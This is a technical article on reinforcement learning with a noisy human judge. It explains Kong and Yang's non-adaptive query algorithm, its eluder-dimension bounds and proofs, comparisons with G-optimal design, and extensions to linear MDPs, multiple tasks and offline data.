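Taken literally, Kong and Yang's definition also fails on this class, because it gives dim(F) = 0 even though the class requires n labels. The class has only n + 1 functions, so dim_E(F, α) and log N(F, α) both stay bounded as α shrinks, and dividing them by log(1/α) gives 0 in the limit. For a finite class, the eluder dimension at a fixed ε is the more sensible measure. If the spike can instead be anywhere on a continuous interval, dim(F) is infinite, as it should be.

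The eluder dimension can also overstate how many queries are needed. Suppose 4,000 points lie on a line with an unknown cut-off, and the learner already knows which label belongs below it. Binary search then finds all 4,000 labels with 12 queries. The eluder dimension of this class is still 4,000, because a learner that asks about the points in order from the bottom can hear "below" each time, and the next point could always be the first one above the cut-off. Binary search needs only 12 queries because the learner sees each answer before choosing the next query. A learner that has to submit all its queries at once would need to ask about every point.

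Researchers in active learning use a different measure, the star number. It is the largest number of points such that, for each one, some function in the class differs from a fixed base function at that point and at none of the others. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it characterises how many labels pool-based active learning needs in the worst case. The star number is 2 for the cut-off class and n for the single spike. The spike is therefore hard however the queries are chosen, while the cut-off is hard only if the queries come in a bad order or all at once.

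### Neural networks

In practice the reward function is usually a neural network. Its most common building block is the ReLU unit, which computes max(0, ⟨θ, x⟩ + b) for inputs x, weights θ and an offset b. A unit with d inputs has only d + 1 adjustable numbers, and its Kolmogorov dimension is at most d + 1, but its eluder dimension grows exponentially with d. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) and Dong, Yang and Ma (*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) proved this independently.

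The proof by Li, Foster and colleagues uses a single unit whose inputs are vectors of length 1. If the offset is negative enough, the output is zero unless x points in almost the same direction as θ. In high dimensions, a huge number of directions can be chosen so that each lies outside the region where the units for the others are active. An output of zero at one of these directions therefore rules out only that direction as θ. For ε = 0.1, the construction gives 3,125 such directions with 10-dimensional inputs and 9.8 million with 20-dimensional inputs.

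The number also grows much faster than log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. For a single ReLU unit with two or more inputs, Kong and Yang's dim(F) is therefore infinite, so their theorem gives no bound on the number of queries.

Dong and colleagues proved that when the reward is a single ReLU unit, any algorithm needs exponentially many samples in the worst case to find the best action, so the difficulty does not come only from how the eluder dimension is defined. Replacing the ReLU with a strictly increasing, smooth function reduces the number to a polynomial in d. This does not help much with deeper networks, because a second layer can combine several leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope below zero and so are strictly increasing, into an ordinary ReLU.

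Learning with a flexible reward class can require many samples even if the true reward is simple. In another of Dong and colleagues' examples, the true reward is linear, but the learner allows for any two-layer network of a certain width. An optimistic algorithm, which always tries the action that could still turn out best, then needs exponentially many samples because it keeps checking for reward spikes that do not exist.

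These are worst-case results, and some algorithms do better by using the structure of a network. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm for one-layer ReLU rewards. Over T rounds, the algorithm's total loss compared with always taking the best action grows only as √T. This is consistent with the exponential lower bound, because the √T rate can leave out a very large factor that depends on the number of inputs.

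Theorists still use the eluder dimension to analyse how language models learn from human feedback. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) both assume that the true preference or reward function lies in a known class, and measure the complexity of that class by its eluder dimension. Such guarantees are informative for linear classes but not for general neural networks.

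Kong and Yang describe their work as a theoretical validation of experiments in which agents learned from few human labels. Their theorem does not cover neural networks, so it supports the experiments with neural reward models only by analogy. The success of those experiments suggests that the rewards people care about are rarely isolated spikes, but the eluder dimension of the network class cannot explain that success. One way to get a usable bound is to freeze all but the last layer of a network, which makes the class linear in the d outputs of the frozen layers, so dim(F) is about d. Because f⋆ has to be in the class, the bound holds only if those outputs already capture what the judge responds to.

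### Simple rewards in complicated environments

Separating labels from exploration saves the most when the reward is much simpler than the transitions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities at each step, and one with 200 states and 5 actions has 200,000. If the reward is linear in three features, the judge's answers have to determine three weights in both cases. Kong and Yang simulate a case like this, with a finite environment that has no special structure and a reward linear in given features.

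According to Kong and Yang, the number of reward labels an ordinary algorithm needs grows with the square of the reward's complexity or the transitions' complexity, whichever is larger. Their own bound contains only the reward's complexity. They say that transitions are generally more complex than rewards in practice, but they do not measure this. The claim is plausible for tasks like the robot arm's.

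In other tasks, the reward is the complicated part. The dials of a safe with a four-digit code turn predictably, but only one of the 10,000 combinations is good, and a judge may have to label all of them. When a language model writes an answer, each action appends a piece of text, so the transitions are known exactly before any exploration. But it can be very hard to describe what makes the answer good, and then almost all of the learning depends on labels.

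## Choosing which states to label, and the proof of the query bound

After K episodes of exploration, the record contains K state-action pairs for each step, one from each episode. Kong and Yang give each step its own pool, response function and set of queries, so their query algorithm runs once for each of the H steps.

### The judge and the noise margin

A label is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". As before, f⋆(z) is the probability that the judge answers "good" for the pair z, and the true reward r(z) is the more likely label.

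Kong and Yang give the example of a robot learning to do a backflip, where a person decides whether each attempt succeeded.

A judge whose answers are close to a coin toss reveals almost nothing, so Kong and Yang assume a noise margin Δ:

|f⋆(z) − 1/2| > Δ for every state-action pair z

An expert who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3. Kong and Yang also assume that the expert's answers are independent, even when the same pair comes up twice.

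The margin matters even with only one pair to label. Suppose the judge labels it m times and the majority decides. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2mΔ²). Being 99% sure takes 26 labels when Δ = 0.3 and about 920 when Δ = 0.05. This is where the 1/Δ² in Kong and Yang's bound comes from. Labeling every pair in the pool this way would take far more labels than there are pairs, so the algorithm must infer most rewards from labels given to other pairs.

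### Querying where plausible functions disagree

Suppose the algorithm has already chosen the pairs z₁, …, z_{k−1}. Their labels will rule out functions that are far from f⋆ on those pairs, but not functions that are close to it there. The algorithm therefore measures how much two functions can still differ at z if they nearly agree on the chosen pairs. Kong and Yang call this the bonus:

b_k(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)| over all f, f′ in F with Σ_{i<k} (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))² ≤ β²

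The constant β is the amount of disagreement that noise in the labels could hide. The full algorithm has six steps.

1. Compute the bonus of every pair in the pool and choose the pair with the largest one.
2. Recompute the bonuses with that pair included, choose again, and continue until there are n choices. The algorithm can choose the same pair repeatedly, and each choice adds its own term to the sum.
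3. Ask the judge to label all n choices.
4. Find the function f̃ in F with the smallest sum of squared differences from the labels.
5. Replace f̃ with a function f̂ that is within Δ/2 of it everywhere, taken from a finite list that covers F to that accuracy.
6. Set the fitted reward r̂(z) to 1 where f̂(z) > 1/2 and to 0 elsewhere.

For a class that is linear in features φ, the bonus has a simple formula if we ignore any limits on the weights:

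b_k(z) = β · √( φ(z)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(z) ), where V is the sum of φφᵀ over the chosen pairs

Wang and colleagues use almost the same square root to steer the agent towards poorly covered parts of the environment, but here V counts labelled pairs instead of visited ones.

In the robot arm example, suppose the response is linear in the grip force g and the tilt t, and the pool includes moves at all four combinations of extreme grip and extreme tilt. The square root is always largest at one of these corners, so the algorithm cycles through them and doesn't query moderate moves. If two linear functions nearly agree at the corners, they nearly agree everywhere in between.

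Let the true response be 0.9 − 0.2g − 0.6t, and let the judge label each corner 25 times:

| Grip g | Tilt t | True probability of "good" | "Good" labels out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |

The least-squares fit to these labels is 0.92 − 0.24g − 0.6t. Of the 100 labels, 20 are wrong, but the fit is never off by more than 0.02. This is fairly lucky, since a typical error at a corner would be 0.06 to 0.08.

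Labelling a random sample of the pool can be much less efficient than using the corner design. Suppose the arm grips hard in half of its recorded moves but tilts the cup in only 1% of them. A random sample then contains so few tilted moves that it takes about 34 times as many labels to estimate the response to those moves with the same accuracy.

With β as large as the proof requires, the algorithm can waste its early choices. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the sum in the definition of the bonus cannot exceed β² until the algorithm has chosen more than β² pairs. Until then the condition excludes nothing, so the bonuses stay the same and the algorithm may keep choosing the same pair. The algorithm avoids this problem if it uses the linear formula directly.

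### All the queries in one batch

The bonus depends on the reward class, the pairs chosen so far and β, but not on any label. The algorithm can therefore choose all n pairs before the judge labels any of them. Kong and Yang call this non-adaptive and consider it an advantage in practice, since the judge receives one list and the program never has to wait for an answer. Similarly, Russo and Van Roy note in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) that in Gaussian models, the uncertainty remaining after a set of measurements depends on where they were taken but not on their results.

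The algorithm ignores the answers when choosing what to label, so it can't use methods such as binary search. It also estimates f⋆ to the same accuracy everywhere, although a rough estimate would be enough for a pair that the judge approves 95% of the time.

An adaptive algorithm can skip such easy cases. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023), examples arrive one at a time, and the learner queries a label only if its current prediction is close to the decision boundary relative to its uncertainty. The worst-case bound on the number of queries still depends on the eluder dimension, even though the learner adapts to the answers.

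*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019) considers the related problem of finding the best of several options whose values are linear in d features. A plan fixed in advance can need d times as many measurements as one tailored to the true weights, and an adaptive algorithm comes close to the tailored plan. This factor may not apply to Kong and Yang's problem, because they want the right reward for every pair in the pool, not just the best one.

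### Accuracy at the queried pairs

Kong and Yang's Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward r̂(z) equals the true reward r(z) for every pair z in the pool. The number of queries for one step of the episode is at most of order:

n = ( dim(F)² + dim(F)·log(1/δ) ) · log²(dim(F)) / Δ²

Here dim(F) is the larger of the eluder and Kolmogorov dimensions.

The proof begins with the pairs that the judge labelled. Write lᵢ for the label of zᵢ, and leave out the argument zᵢ to keep the formulas short. The squared error of the fit splits into three parts:

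Σ (f̃ − lᵢ)² = Σ (f̃ − f⋆)² + 2 Σ (f̃ − f⋆)(f⋆ − lᵢ) + Σ (f⋆ − lᵢ)²

Since f̃ has the smallest squared error in the class, the left side is at most Σ (f⋆ − lᵢ)². Cancelling that term gives:

Σ (f̃ − f⋆)² ≤ 2 · | Σ (f̃ − f⋆)(f⋆ − lᵢ) |

The difference f⋆ − lᵢ is the noise in a label, and it is zero on average. If f̃ were a fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the right side to a constant times √(Σ (f̃ − f⋆)²) · √(log(1/δ)). But f̃ depends on the labels, so the inequality has to hold for every function it could turn out to be. Kong and Yang apply it to each function in a cover of F with accuracy 1/n, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(N(F, 1/n)/δ), where N(F, 1/n) is the covering number. Dividing both sides by the square root then gives:

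√( Σ (f̃ − f⋆)² ) ≤ C · √( log N(F, 1/n) + log(1/δ) )

The algorithm uses a bound of this form as β. The total error on the queried pairs therefore grows only with the logarithm of n, so the average error per query shrinks as n increases.

Choosing the pairs in one batch makes this step easier. Since the choices do not depend on the labels, the labels are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly.

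### How often a bonus can be large

The next step shows that the algorithm cannot keep finding pairs with large bonuses. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains the eluder dimension as the number of times a new point can be a surprise when the estimates at all earlier points are good. The labels are noisy, so the estimates at earlier points are good only up to a total squared error of β², and this allows more surprises. The number of chosen pairs whose bonus exceeds ε when the algorithm chooses them is at most:

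( β²/ε² + 1 ) · D, where D = dim_E(F, ε)

To see why, we can go through these high-bonus pairs in order and put each into the first of m groups on which it is ε-independent. Each pair in a group is then ε-independent of the ones before it, so by the definition of the eluder dimension each group holds at most D pairs. If there are more than m·D high-bonus pairs, at least one fits into none of the groups and is therefore ε-dependent on all m of them.

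Because this leftover pair had a bonus above ε, two functions f and f′ differ by more than ε there, while their squared differences over all the earlier choices sum to at most β². Dependence on a group means that if two functions' squared differences on the group sum to at most ε², the functions differ by at most ε at the pair. So the squared differences between f and f′ must sum to more than ε² on each of the m groups. The groups do not overlap, so m·ε² < β², which gives m < β²/ε². There are therefore at most (β²/ε² + 1)·D high-bonus pairs.

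Russo and Van Roy proved this result for agents that choose actions while learning, with 4β² in place of β². The factor of 4 appears because they compare each function with a central estimate, so two functions can be twice as far from each other as from that estimate.

Kong and Yang use the count to bound the sum of the bonuses. If the k-th largest bonus is b, then k bonuses are at least b, so k is at most about (β²/b² + 1)·D. Solving for b gives at most β·√(D/(k − D)), and adding up over all k gives:

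Σ b_k(z_k) ≤ 1 + D + 2β·√(D·n), with D now equal to dim_E(F, 1/n)

### From the queried pairs to the whole pool

Adding a pair to the chosen ones adds a non-negative term to the sum that must stay below β². Fewer functions f and f′ then meet the condition, so the bonus of any given pair can only stay the same or fall. The algorithm always takes the largest bonus, so the bonuses of its successive choices never increase either, and the last one is at most the average. For every z in the pool and large n:

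b_n(z) ≤ b_n(z_n) ≤ (1/n) · Σ b_k(z_k) ≤ about 2β·√(D/n)

With n of order β²·D/Δ², every bonus in the pool is at most Δ/2.

The functions f⋆ and f̃ both belong to F, and by the regression step their total disagreement on the chosen pairs is at most β, so they are among the functions compared in the definition of the bonus. Hence |f̃(z) − f⋆(z)| ≤ b_n(z) ≤ Δ/2 for every z in the pool, including pairs the judge never saw. Replacing f̃ with f̂ adds at most Δ/2, so f̂(z) is within Δ of f⋆(z). Since f⋆(z) is more than Δ away from 1/2, f̂(z) is on the same side of 1/2, and the fitted reward is correct. For instance, if Δ = 0.3 and f⋆(z) = 0.85, then f̂(z) is at least 0.55.

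The proof gives correct rewards even without the rounding in step 5, because f̃ is already within Δ/2 of f⋆. Rounding restricts the fitted reward to a finite list, which simplifies the proof for the planner. Kong and Yang expect that a finer analysis could make the rounding unnecessary.

The proof also works without the sum of bonuses. If the last chosen pair had a bonus above Δ/2, then all n chosen pairs did, and the count from the previous step would imply n ≤ (4β²/Δ² + 1)·dim_E(F, Δ/2). Any larger n therefore guarantees that the last bonus is at most Δ/2. This version of the bound uses the eluder dimension at a fixed accuracy, so it also covers finite classes such as the single good pair, where dim(F) fails.

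### Where the pool size drops out

The number of pairs in the pool, K, does not appear in the proof because Kong and Yang extend Hoeffding's inequality over the functions in a cover, and the number of those functions depends only on the class F and the number of queries n. Bounding the error separately at each pair in the pool would require the inequality to hold K times, which would add log K to the number of queries.

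The bound on the number of large bonuses does not depend on K either, because the eluder dimension limits how many can occur in any sequence of state-action pairs, whichever pool the pairs come from. The theorem would therefore hold even for an infinite pool, although a larger pool requires more computation because the algorithm has more pairs to compare.

K drops out of the bound, and so does ε, which affects only the number of episodes. The horizon H remains because there are H separate sets of queries, each with a failure probability of δ/(2H). The total number of queries is of order H·dim(F)²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors.

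The logarithmic factor in Theorem 1 is slightly too small. The proof multiplies an eluder dimension of about dim(F)·log n by a β² of about dim(F)·log n + log(1/δ), which gives a factor of log² n. Because n is proportional to 1/Δ², this factor depends on log(1/Δ), which the theorem leaves out. The theorem's formula also gives zero queries when dim(F) = 1, since log(1) = 0. Replacing log²(dim(F)) with log² n fixes both problems, and the bound still does not depend on K or ε.

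### The bound in numbers

For a reward that is linear in five features, dim(F) is about 5. If the judge is right 80% of the time, Δ = 0.3 and the main term of the bound, dim(F)²/Δ², is 25/0.09, or about 278 queries for each step of the episode. If the judge is right 55% of the time, Δ = 0.05 and the term is 25/0.0025 = 10,000, which is 36 times as large. Over ten steps, the totals are about 2,800 and 100,000 queries.

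These figures leave out large constants and logarithmic factors. For the earlier class with three weights between 0 and 1, the constants in Kong and Yang's proof give more than 80,000 queries per step at Δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, although dim²/Δ² is only 100. In their own simulation, with five features and Δ = 0.05, about 150 queries were enough for a good policy. The theorem therefore shows what the number of queries depends on, but it is not useful for deciding how many labels to collect.

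### Is the square needed?

The bound contains two factors of dim(F). One comes from the eluder dimension and reflects how many different pairs the judge has to label. The other comes from the covering number, because the proof has to control the noise for all functions at once. For linear classes, an older method from statistics allows each factor to be examined separately.

A G-optimal design spreads the queries so that the least certain pair in the pool is as certain as possible. Let ρ(z) be the share of queries that goes to pair z, and let G be the sum of ρ(z)·φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ over the pool. The design minimises the largest value of φᵀG⁻¹φ. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is exactly d for any pool whose features span d dimensions, and *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses their theorem. The design never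 needs more than d(d+1)/2 different pairs. For the robot arm, it puts a quarter of the queries on each corner, and the minimum is 3.

Now give pair z a total of n·ρ(z) queries, rounded up. The error of the least-squares fit at any pair is a weighted sum of the noise in the labels, and the squared weights add up to φᵀV⁻¹φ, which is at most d/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error at that pair exceeds Δ with probability at most 2·exp(−2nΔ²/d). If the pool contains M different feature vectors, the probability that this happens for any of them is at most M times as large. Setting the result equal to δ gives:

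n = d · log(2M/δ) / (2Δ²)

This bound has one factor of d instead of two, but it depends on M, the number of distinct pairs in the pool. In a finite environment M is at most S × A, so it eventually stops growing. In a large environment nearly every recorded pair can be different, so M can be close to the number of episodes. Halving ε requires about four times as many episodes, which in that case adds d·log(4)/(2Δ²) labels per step, or about 39 for five features and Δ = 0.3.

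The dependence on M can also be removed for the same design, at the price of the second d. A standard tail bound limits the total squared error on the queried pairs to (d + 2√(d·log(1/δ)) + 2·log(1/δ))/4. The squared error at any single pair is at most d/n times this total, so the following number of queries is enough for any pool:

n = d · ( d + 2√(d·log(1/δ)) + 2·log(1/δ) ) / (4Δ²)

Lattimore and colleagues mention a similar improvement for problems where the number of options is exponential in d. The table compares the two formulas for Δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, before rounding up. Rounding up adds at most d(d+1)/2 queries.

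| Features d | One factor of d, M = 1 million | One factor of d, M = 1 trillion | Two factors of d, any M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 531 | 915 | 331 |
| 20 | 2,124 | 3,659 | 2,689 |
| 100 | 10,619 | 18,294 | 42,258 |

Both formulas apply to the same design, so the smaller number is always enough. With five features, the formula with the square gives the smaller number for any pool with more than about 740 different feature vectors. With 100 features and a pool of a million, it gives about four times as many labels as the other formula. Even then, making the pool a million times larger raises the other formula's number by only 72%. The formula with the square gives a count that stays strictly constant as the pool grows, and the square makes a noticeable difference to that count only when there are many features.

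For three features, the formula with the square gives 164 queries per step, compared with more than 80,000 from the constants in Kong and Yang's proof. Most of this gap comes from the analysis, not the choice of queries. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to compute a nearly G-optimal design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which at each iteration picks the state-action pair with the largest φᵀG⁻¹φ. Kong and Yang's algorithm does much the same when the reward is linear. Finding the best whole-number allocation is NP-hard, according to *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014), but an approximate allocation is good enough.

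Kong and Yang call their query complexity minimal, meaning that it does not depend on the environment or on ε. They do not prove that dim(F)² is necessary. Some dependence on d is unavoidable, because if each of d pairs has its own feature, a label for one pair gives no information about the others. Each pair then needs on the order of 1/Δ² labels, so the total is at least on the order of d/Δ².

The comparison with G-optimal designs holds only for linear classes. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) points out that for logistic models the best achievable value can be much larger than d. How much a logistic label reveals about the weights also depends on the weights, so one cannot compute the best set of queries without first seeing some answers. Kong and Yang's algorithm needs no answers in advance and works for any class with finite dim(F),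 though its bound can be very large for a decisive logistic judge.

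## From correct labels to a near-optimal policy

After the queries, the fitted reward r̂ is correct for every state-action pair in the pool. The policy that the planner computes from r̂ may visit other pairs, where r̂ can be wrong. Planning makes these errors worse because the policy avoids pairs that r̂ wrongly rates as bad but tends to visit those it wrongly rates as good. For example, suppose the agent can return at every step to a pair whose true reward is 0 but which r̂ rates as 1. With a horizon of 10, the planner could then compute an expected total reward of 10 when the true total is 0.

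Developers who train language models on human feedback face the same problem. They fit a reward model to people's ratings of answers from one version of the model, then train the language model to score highly, and its answers drift away from the rated ones. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the reward model's training data and the regions that the optimised policy emphasises. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes refitting the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to the rated answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. Kong and Yang fit the reward only once, so they need the exploration data to cover everywhere a policy could often go.

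### Planning error and reward error

Write V(π; r) for the value of policy π under the true reward r, and V(π; r̂) for its value under the fitted one. Let π⋆ be the best policy under r, and π̂ the policy that the planner returns. The loss of π̂ splits into three parts:

V(π⋆; r) − V(π̂; r) = [ V(π⋆; r) − V(π⋆; r̂) ] + [ V(π⋆; r̂) − V(π̂; r̂) ] + [ V(π̂; r̂) − V(π̂; r) ]

The middle bracket is at most the planning error, which is how far π̂ falls short of the best policy for r̂. This error comes from imperfect estimates of the transitions, and more episodes reduce it. The outer brackets, which make up the reward error, compare r with r̂ along the paths of π⋆ and π̂. Both are zero if r̂ is correct wherever those two policies go. The learner knows neither policy during exploration, so the data must keep the reward error small for every policy.

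### Finite environments: unvisited pairs get the maximum value

In a finite environment, the planner can be set up so that it never relies on r̂ at an unvisited pair. Kong and Yang's planner goes through the record again from the beginning. For each k from 1 to K, it estimates the transitions from the first k − 1 episodes and computes values backwards from the last step:

Q_h(s, a) = min{ H − h + 1, r̂_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂_h(s′|s, a)·V_{h+1}(s′) + Γ_h(s, a) }

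Here V_{h+1}(s′) is the largest Q_{h+1}(s′, a′) over all actions a′. The bonus Γ is about H/√N for a pair with N visits, and never more than H. An unvisited pair gets the full bonus of H, which raises its value to the cap of H − h + 1, the largest total reward possible from step h to the end. The value reaches this cap whether r̂ is 0 or 1 at that pair, so it doesn't depend on the missing label.

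This makes unvisited pairs look attractive, and the resulting policies do steer towards them. They rarely arrive, because the exploring agent was already maximising a similar bonus. If some policy could reach an unvisited pair in one episode out of ten, the agent would have had a strong incentive to go there itself. Let π_k be the policy that the planner computes at the k-th pass, V_k the planner's estimate of its value, and B_k the exploring agent's estimate of the largest total bonus available in episode k. Kong and Yang show that

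V⋆ − V(π_k) ≤ V_k − V(π_k) ≤ e·B_k, with e ≈ 2.718

The first inequality holds because the planner never underestimates the best achievable value. The sum of B_k over all K episodes grows as √K, plus a term that depends on K only logarithmically, so the average loss shrinks as 1/√K. The planner returns one of its K policies at random, which turns the bound on the average loss into a guarantee for the returned policy.

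The planner uses r̂ only at visited pairs, where it matches the true reward, so it returns the same policy as it would with the true reward. Because the true reward was fixed before exploration, the transition estimates have to be accurate for only one optimal value function. The leading term therefore avoids the extra factor of S in the reward-free guarantee, which a reward fitted to the exploration data would normally require.

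### Large environments: hidden states

In a linear MDP, the agent may never see the same state twice. The planner can still predict where an unrecorded state-action pair leads if its features resemble those of recorded pairs. The bonus for that pair can then be small, so the fitted reward affects the plan. That reward may be wrong even when the data cover the transition features well, because the judge's response may depend on things those features leave out.

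Kong and Yang handle this with an extra assumption. They require all the numbers in φ(s, a) and μ_h(s′), whose product gives the probability of moving to s′, to be non-negative. Let μ̄[j] be the sum of μ_h(s′)[j] over all next states s′. Then each transition splits into two draws:

ψ(j | s, a) = φ(s, a)[j] · μ̄[j] and ν(s′ | j) = μ_h(s′)[j] / μ̄[j]

The environment first draws one of d hidden states j with probability ψ(j | s, a), then draws the next state from ν(· | j). Both are probability distributions because their entries are non-negative and add up to 1. For the robot arm, a firm grip might lead to "cup steady" with probability 0.9 and "cup slipping" with probability 0.1, and the next camera image would depend only on which of the two occurred.

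A policy can change how often each hidden state occurs, but not the distribution of states that follows it. The states that any policy visits at a given step are therefore drawn from a mixture of the same d distributions. If r̂ is accurate on each of these distributions, it is accurate for every policy. The algorithm doesn't have to identify the hidden states, which appear only in the proof.

The assumption is restrictive. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved in *FLAMBE* that some environments can be represented with on the order of n² features if negative values are allowed, but need a number of hidden states that grows exponentially with n. Rewriting such an environment with non-negative features would make d, and with it the number of episodes, exponentially large. The hidden-state model is still more flexible than the block MDPs mentioned earlier, in which no two hidden states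 can produce the same observation. Agarwal and colleagues construct environments with any number of states that this model can represent with only two hidden states, whereas a block MDP would need one for every state.

### Replacing the recorded actions

The states that follow a hidden state are a fair sample of what any policy would encounter there, but the recorded actions are not, because the exploring agent chose them. If the agent always gripped hard when a cup was slipping, the pool would contain no rewards for a loose grip in that situation.

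In the linear case, the algorithm therefore replaces each recorded action with a uniformly random one before choosing queries. The pool then pairs recorded states with random actions, while the planner still estimates transitions from the actions the agent took. In the finite case, the algorithm keeps the recorded actions.

The judge now has to rate actions that nobody carried out. This is feasible if a person can look at a picture of the rack and decide whether a proposed move is sensible. It is harder in Kong and Yang's backflip example, because there is no attempt to watch when an action has been substituted.

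### From the pool to unseen states

The fitted reward comes from a finite list R of candidates, thanks to the rounding step in the labelling algorithm. Suppose that a candidate is wrong on a share w of the pairs that follow some hidden state. The chance that it is nevertheless correct on m independent pairs from there is (1 − w)^m, which is at most exp(−wm). Adding up this chance over the whole list, and allowing a failure probability of δ, shows that a candidate that is correct on all m pairs has an error of at most:

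w ≤ ( log |R| + log(1/δ) ) / m

Kong and Yang use log(K/δ) instead of log(1/δ) because m is not known in advance and can be as large as K. The size of the list enters as log |R|, which is at most about dim(F)·log(1/Δ).

Here m is the number of recorded pairs, not labels. Once a few hundred noisy labels have determined the rewards of the whole pool, every recorded pair serves as a correctly labelled example. Further exploration therefore makes r̂ more accurate on unseen states without requiring more labels from the judge.

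For the earlier class with three weights between 0 and 1, four values per weight are enough at Δ = 0.3, so the list has 64 candidates. If a hidden state appears 500 times in 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, the bound gives w ≤ (4.2 + 13.8)/500, or 3.6%. This is an average over random actions. With four actions, all the errors could fall on the one the policy takes, which would raise the error rate for that action to about 14%. A policy that reaches this hidden state in 5% of episodes then loses at most about 0.007 from wrong rewards there.

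A policy that met it in every episode could lose 0.14, so the proof also has to show that no policy can reach a hidden state far more often than the exploring agent did. This follows from the exploration bonus. Leaving out logarithms, Kong and Yang obtain for every policy:

reward error ≤ A·d·dim(F) · √( dim(F)·d³H⁴ / K )

The square-root term measures how well exploration covered the features a policy can reach, and it also bounds the planning error. The factor multiplying it comes from the possible errors in r̂ across d hidden states and A actions.

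This argument does not use the information that the labels give directly about unseen pairs. The fitted response is within Δ/2 of the true one at any pair whose labelling bonus is at most Δ/2, whether or not the pair is in the pool. For instance, the labels at the four corners of grip and tilt also determine the labels of moves that the robot arm never made. When the reward class is as simple as in this example, the true reward error can be far below the bound.

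### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Kong and Yang's Theorem 2 gives the following counts for finding an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The counts omit constants and logarithmic factors. The examples use A = 5, H = 10 and ε = 0.2, with S = 20 in the finite case, and d = 10 and dim(F) = 5 in the linear case.

| Environment | Episodes | In the example | Reward queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
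| Finite | SAH⁴/ε² + S²AH³/ε | 25 million + 10 million | H·dim(F)²/Δ² |
| Linear with non-negative features | A²d⁵dim(F)³H⁴/ε² | 78 trillion | H·dim(F)²/Δ² |

The number of queries is the same in both rows and does not contain ε.

In the finite case, the 35 million episodes are fewer than the 50 million given by the best reward-free bound, which has to cover every reward. Ridel and Cohen's leading term for a reward on a fixed list has one less factor of H, although their second term is larger in this example. Their exploration method could probably replace Kong and Yang's without affecting the labels. The only requirement is a planner that ignores the fitted reward at unvisited pairs.

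The reward error makes the linear count so large. The planning error alone would require dim(F)·d³H⁴/ε², or 1.25 billion episodes, and the reward error multiplies this by A²d²dim(F)², which is 62,500 here. In this bound, keeping the number of labels fixed therefore requires many more exploration episodes. The total of 78 trillion may be acceptable in a fast simulator but is not feasible for a physical robot. Kong and Yang do not show that this many are necessary.

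### Many tasks in one environment

Kong and Yang remark that the same exploration data can serve N tasks if the permitted failure probability of each is reduced from δ to δ/N, which keeps the chance of any failure below δ. This increases the number of episodes only by a factor polylogarithmic in N. In the finite example with δ = 0.01, going from one task to 100 raises the leading term by about 35% and the second term by just over 80%.

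Each task still needs its own H·dim(F)²/Δ² queries, so 100 tasks need about 100 times as many labels as one. The count per task also rises slightly because of the smaller failure probability. In the finite case, the extra factor of S returns if the choice of tasks depends on the exploration data.

Some growth in the number of episodes is unavoidable. Chen and Zhang (2026) proved in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that N reward functions require at least SAH³·min{log N, S}/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, even when the agent knows all of them before it explores. Their algorithm nearly matches this bound when log N is at most S. It picks a reward at random for each learning episode and gradually favours those whose best value is still most uncertain. An agent that has to ask a judge for its rewards cannot explore this way, because it has no pool to ask about until it has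 explored.

Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) had already studied a single exploration phase for N tasks with unknown rewards in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Each recorded step in their setting comes with one noisy reward sample for each task, so a task needs K × H rewards. Their algorithm needs on the order of log(N)·H⁵SA/ε² episodes, and they proved that the number must keep growing with log N however many tasks there are. Because each visit gives only one sample per task, adding tasks makes it more likely that the samples for at least one are misleading, and only more visits can correct that. Kong and Yang's judge can label the same pair repeatedly, so extra queries can correct for noise without more visits.

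### When the data already exist

Sometimes the agent cannot explore and has only a fixed dataset, such as a log of past operation. For a finite environment, Kong and Yang apply the same labelling algorithm to the dataset but make the planner pessimistic about uncertainty. It now subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of visits N grows, and it assigns an unvisited pair a value of zero, again regardless of r̂. Pessimism is safer here because no exploration phase has ensured that unvisited pairs are hard to reach.

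Their Theorem 3 bounds the loss of the resulting policy by:

V⋆ − V(π̂) ≤ 2H·√( S·log(SAHK/δ) ) · E_π⋆[ Σ_h 1/√( N_h(s_h, a_h) + 1 ) ]

The average is over the pairs that the best policy visits, so the data need to cover only those pairs. The only condition on the dataset is that each recorded next state was drawn from the environment's transition probabilities, given everything recorded before it. The number of queries is again of order H·dim(F)²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors.

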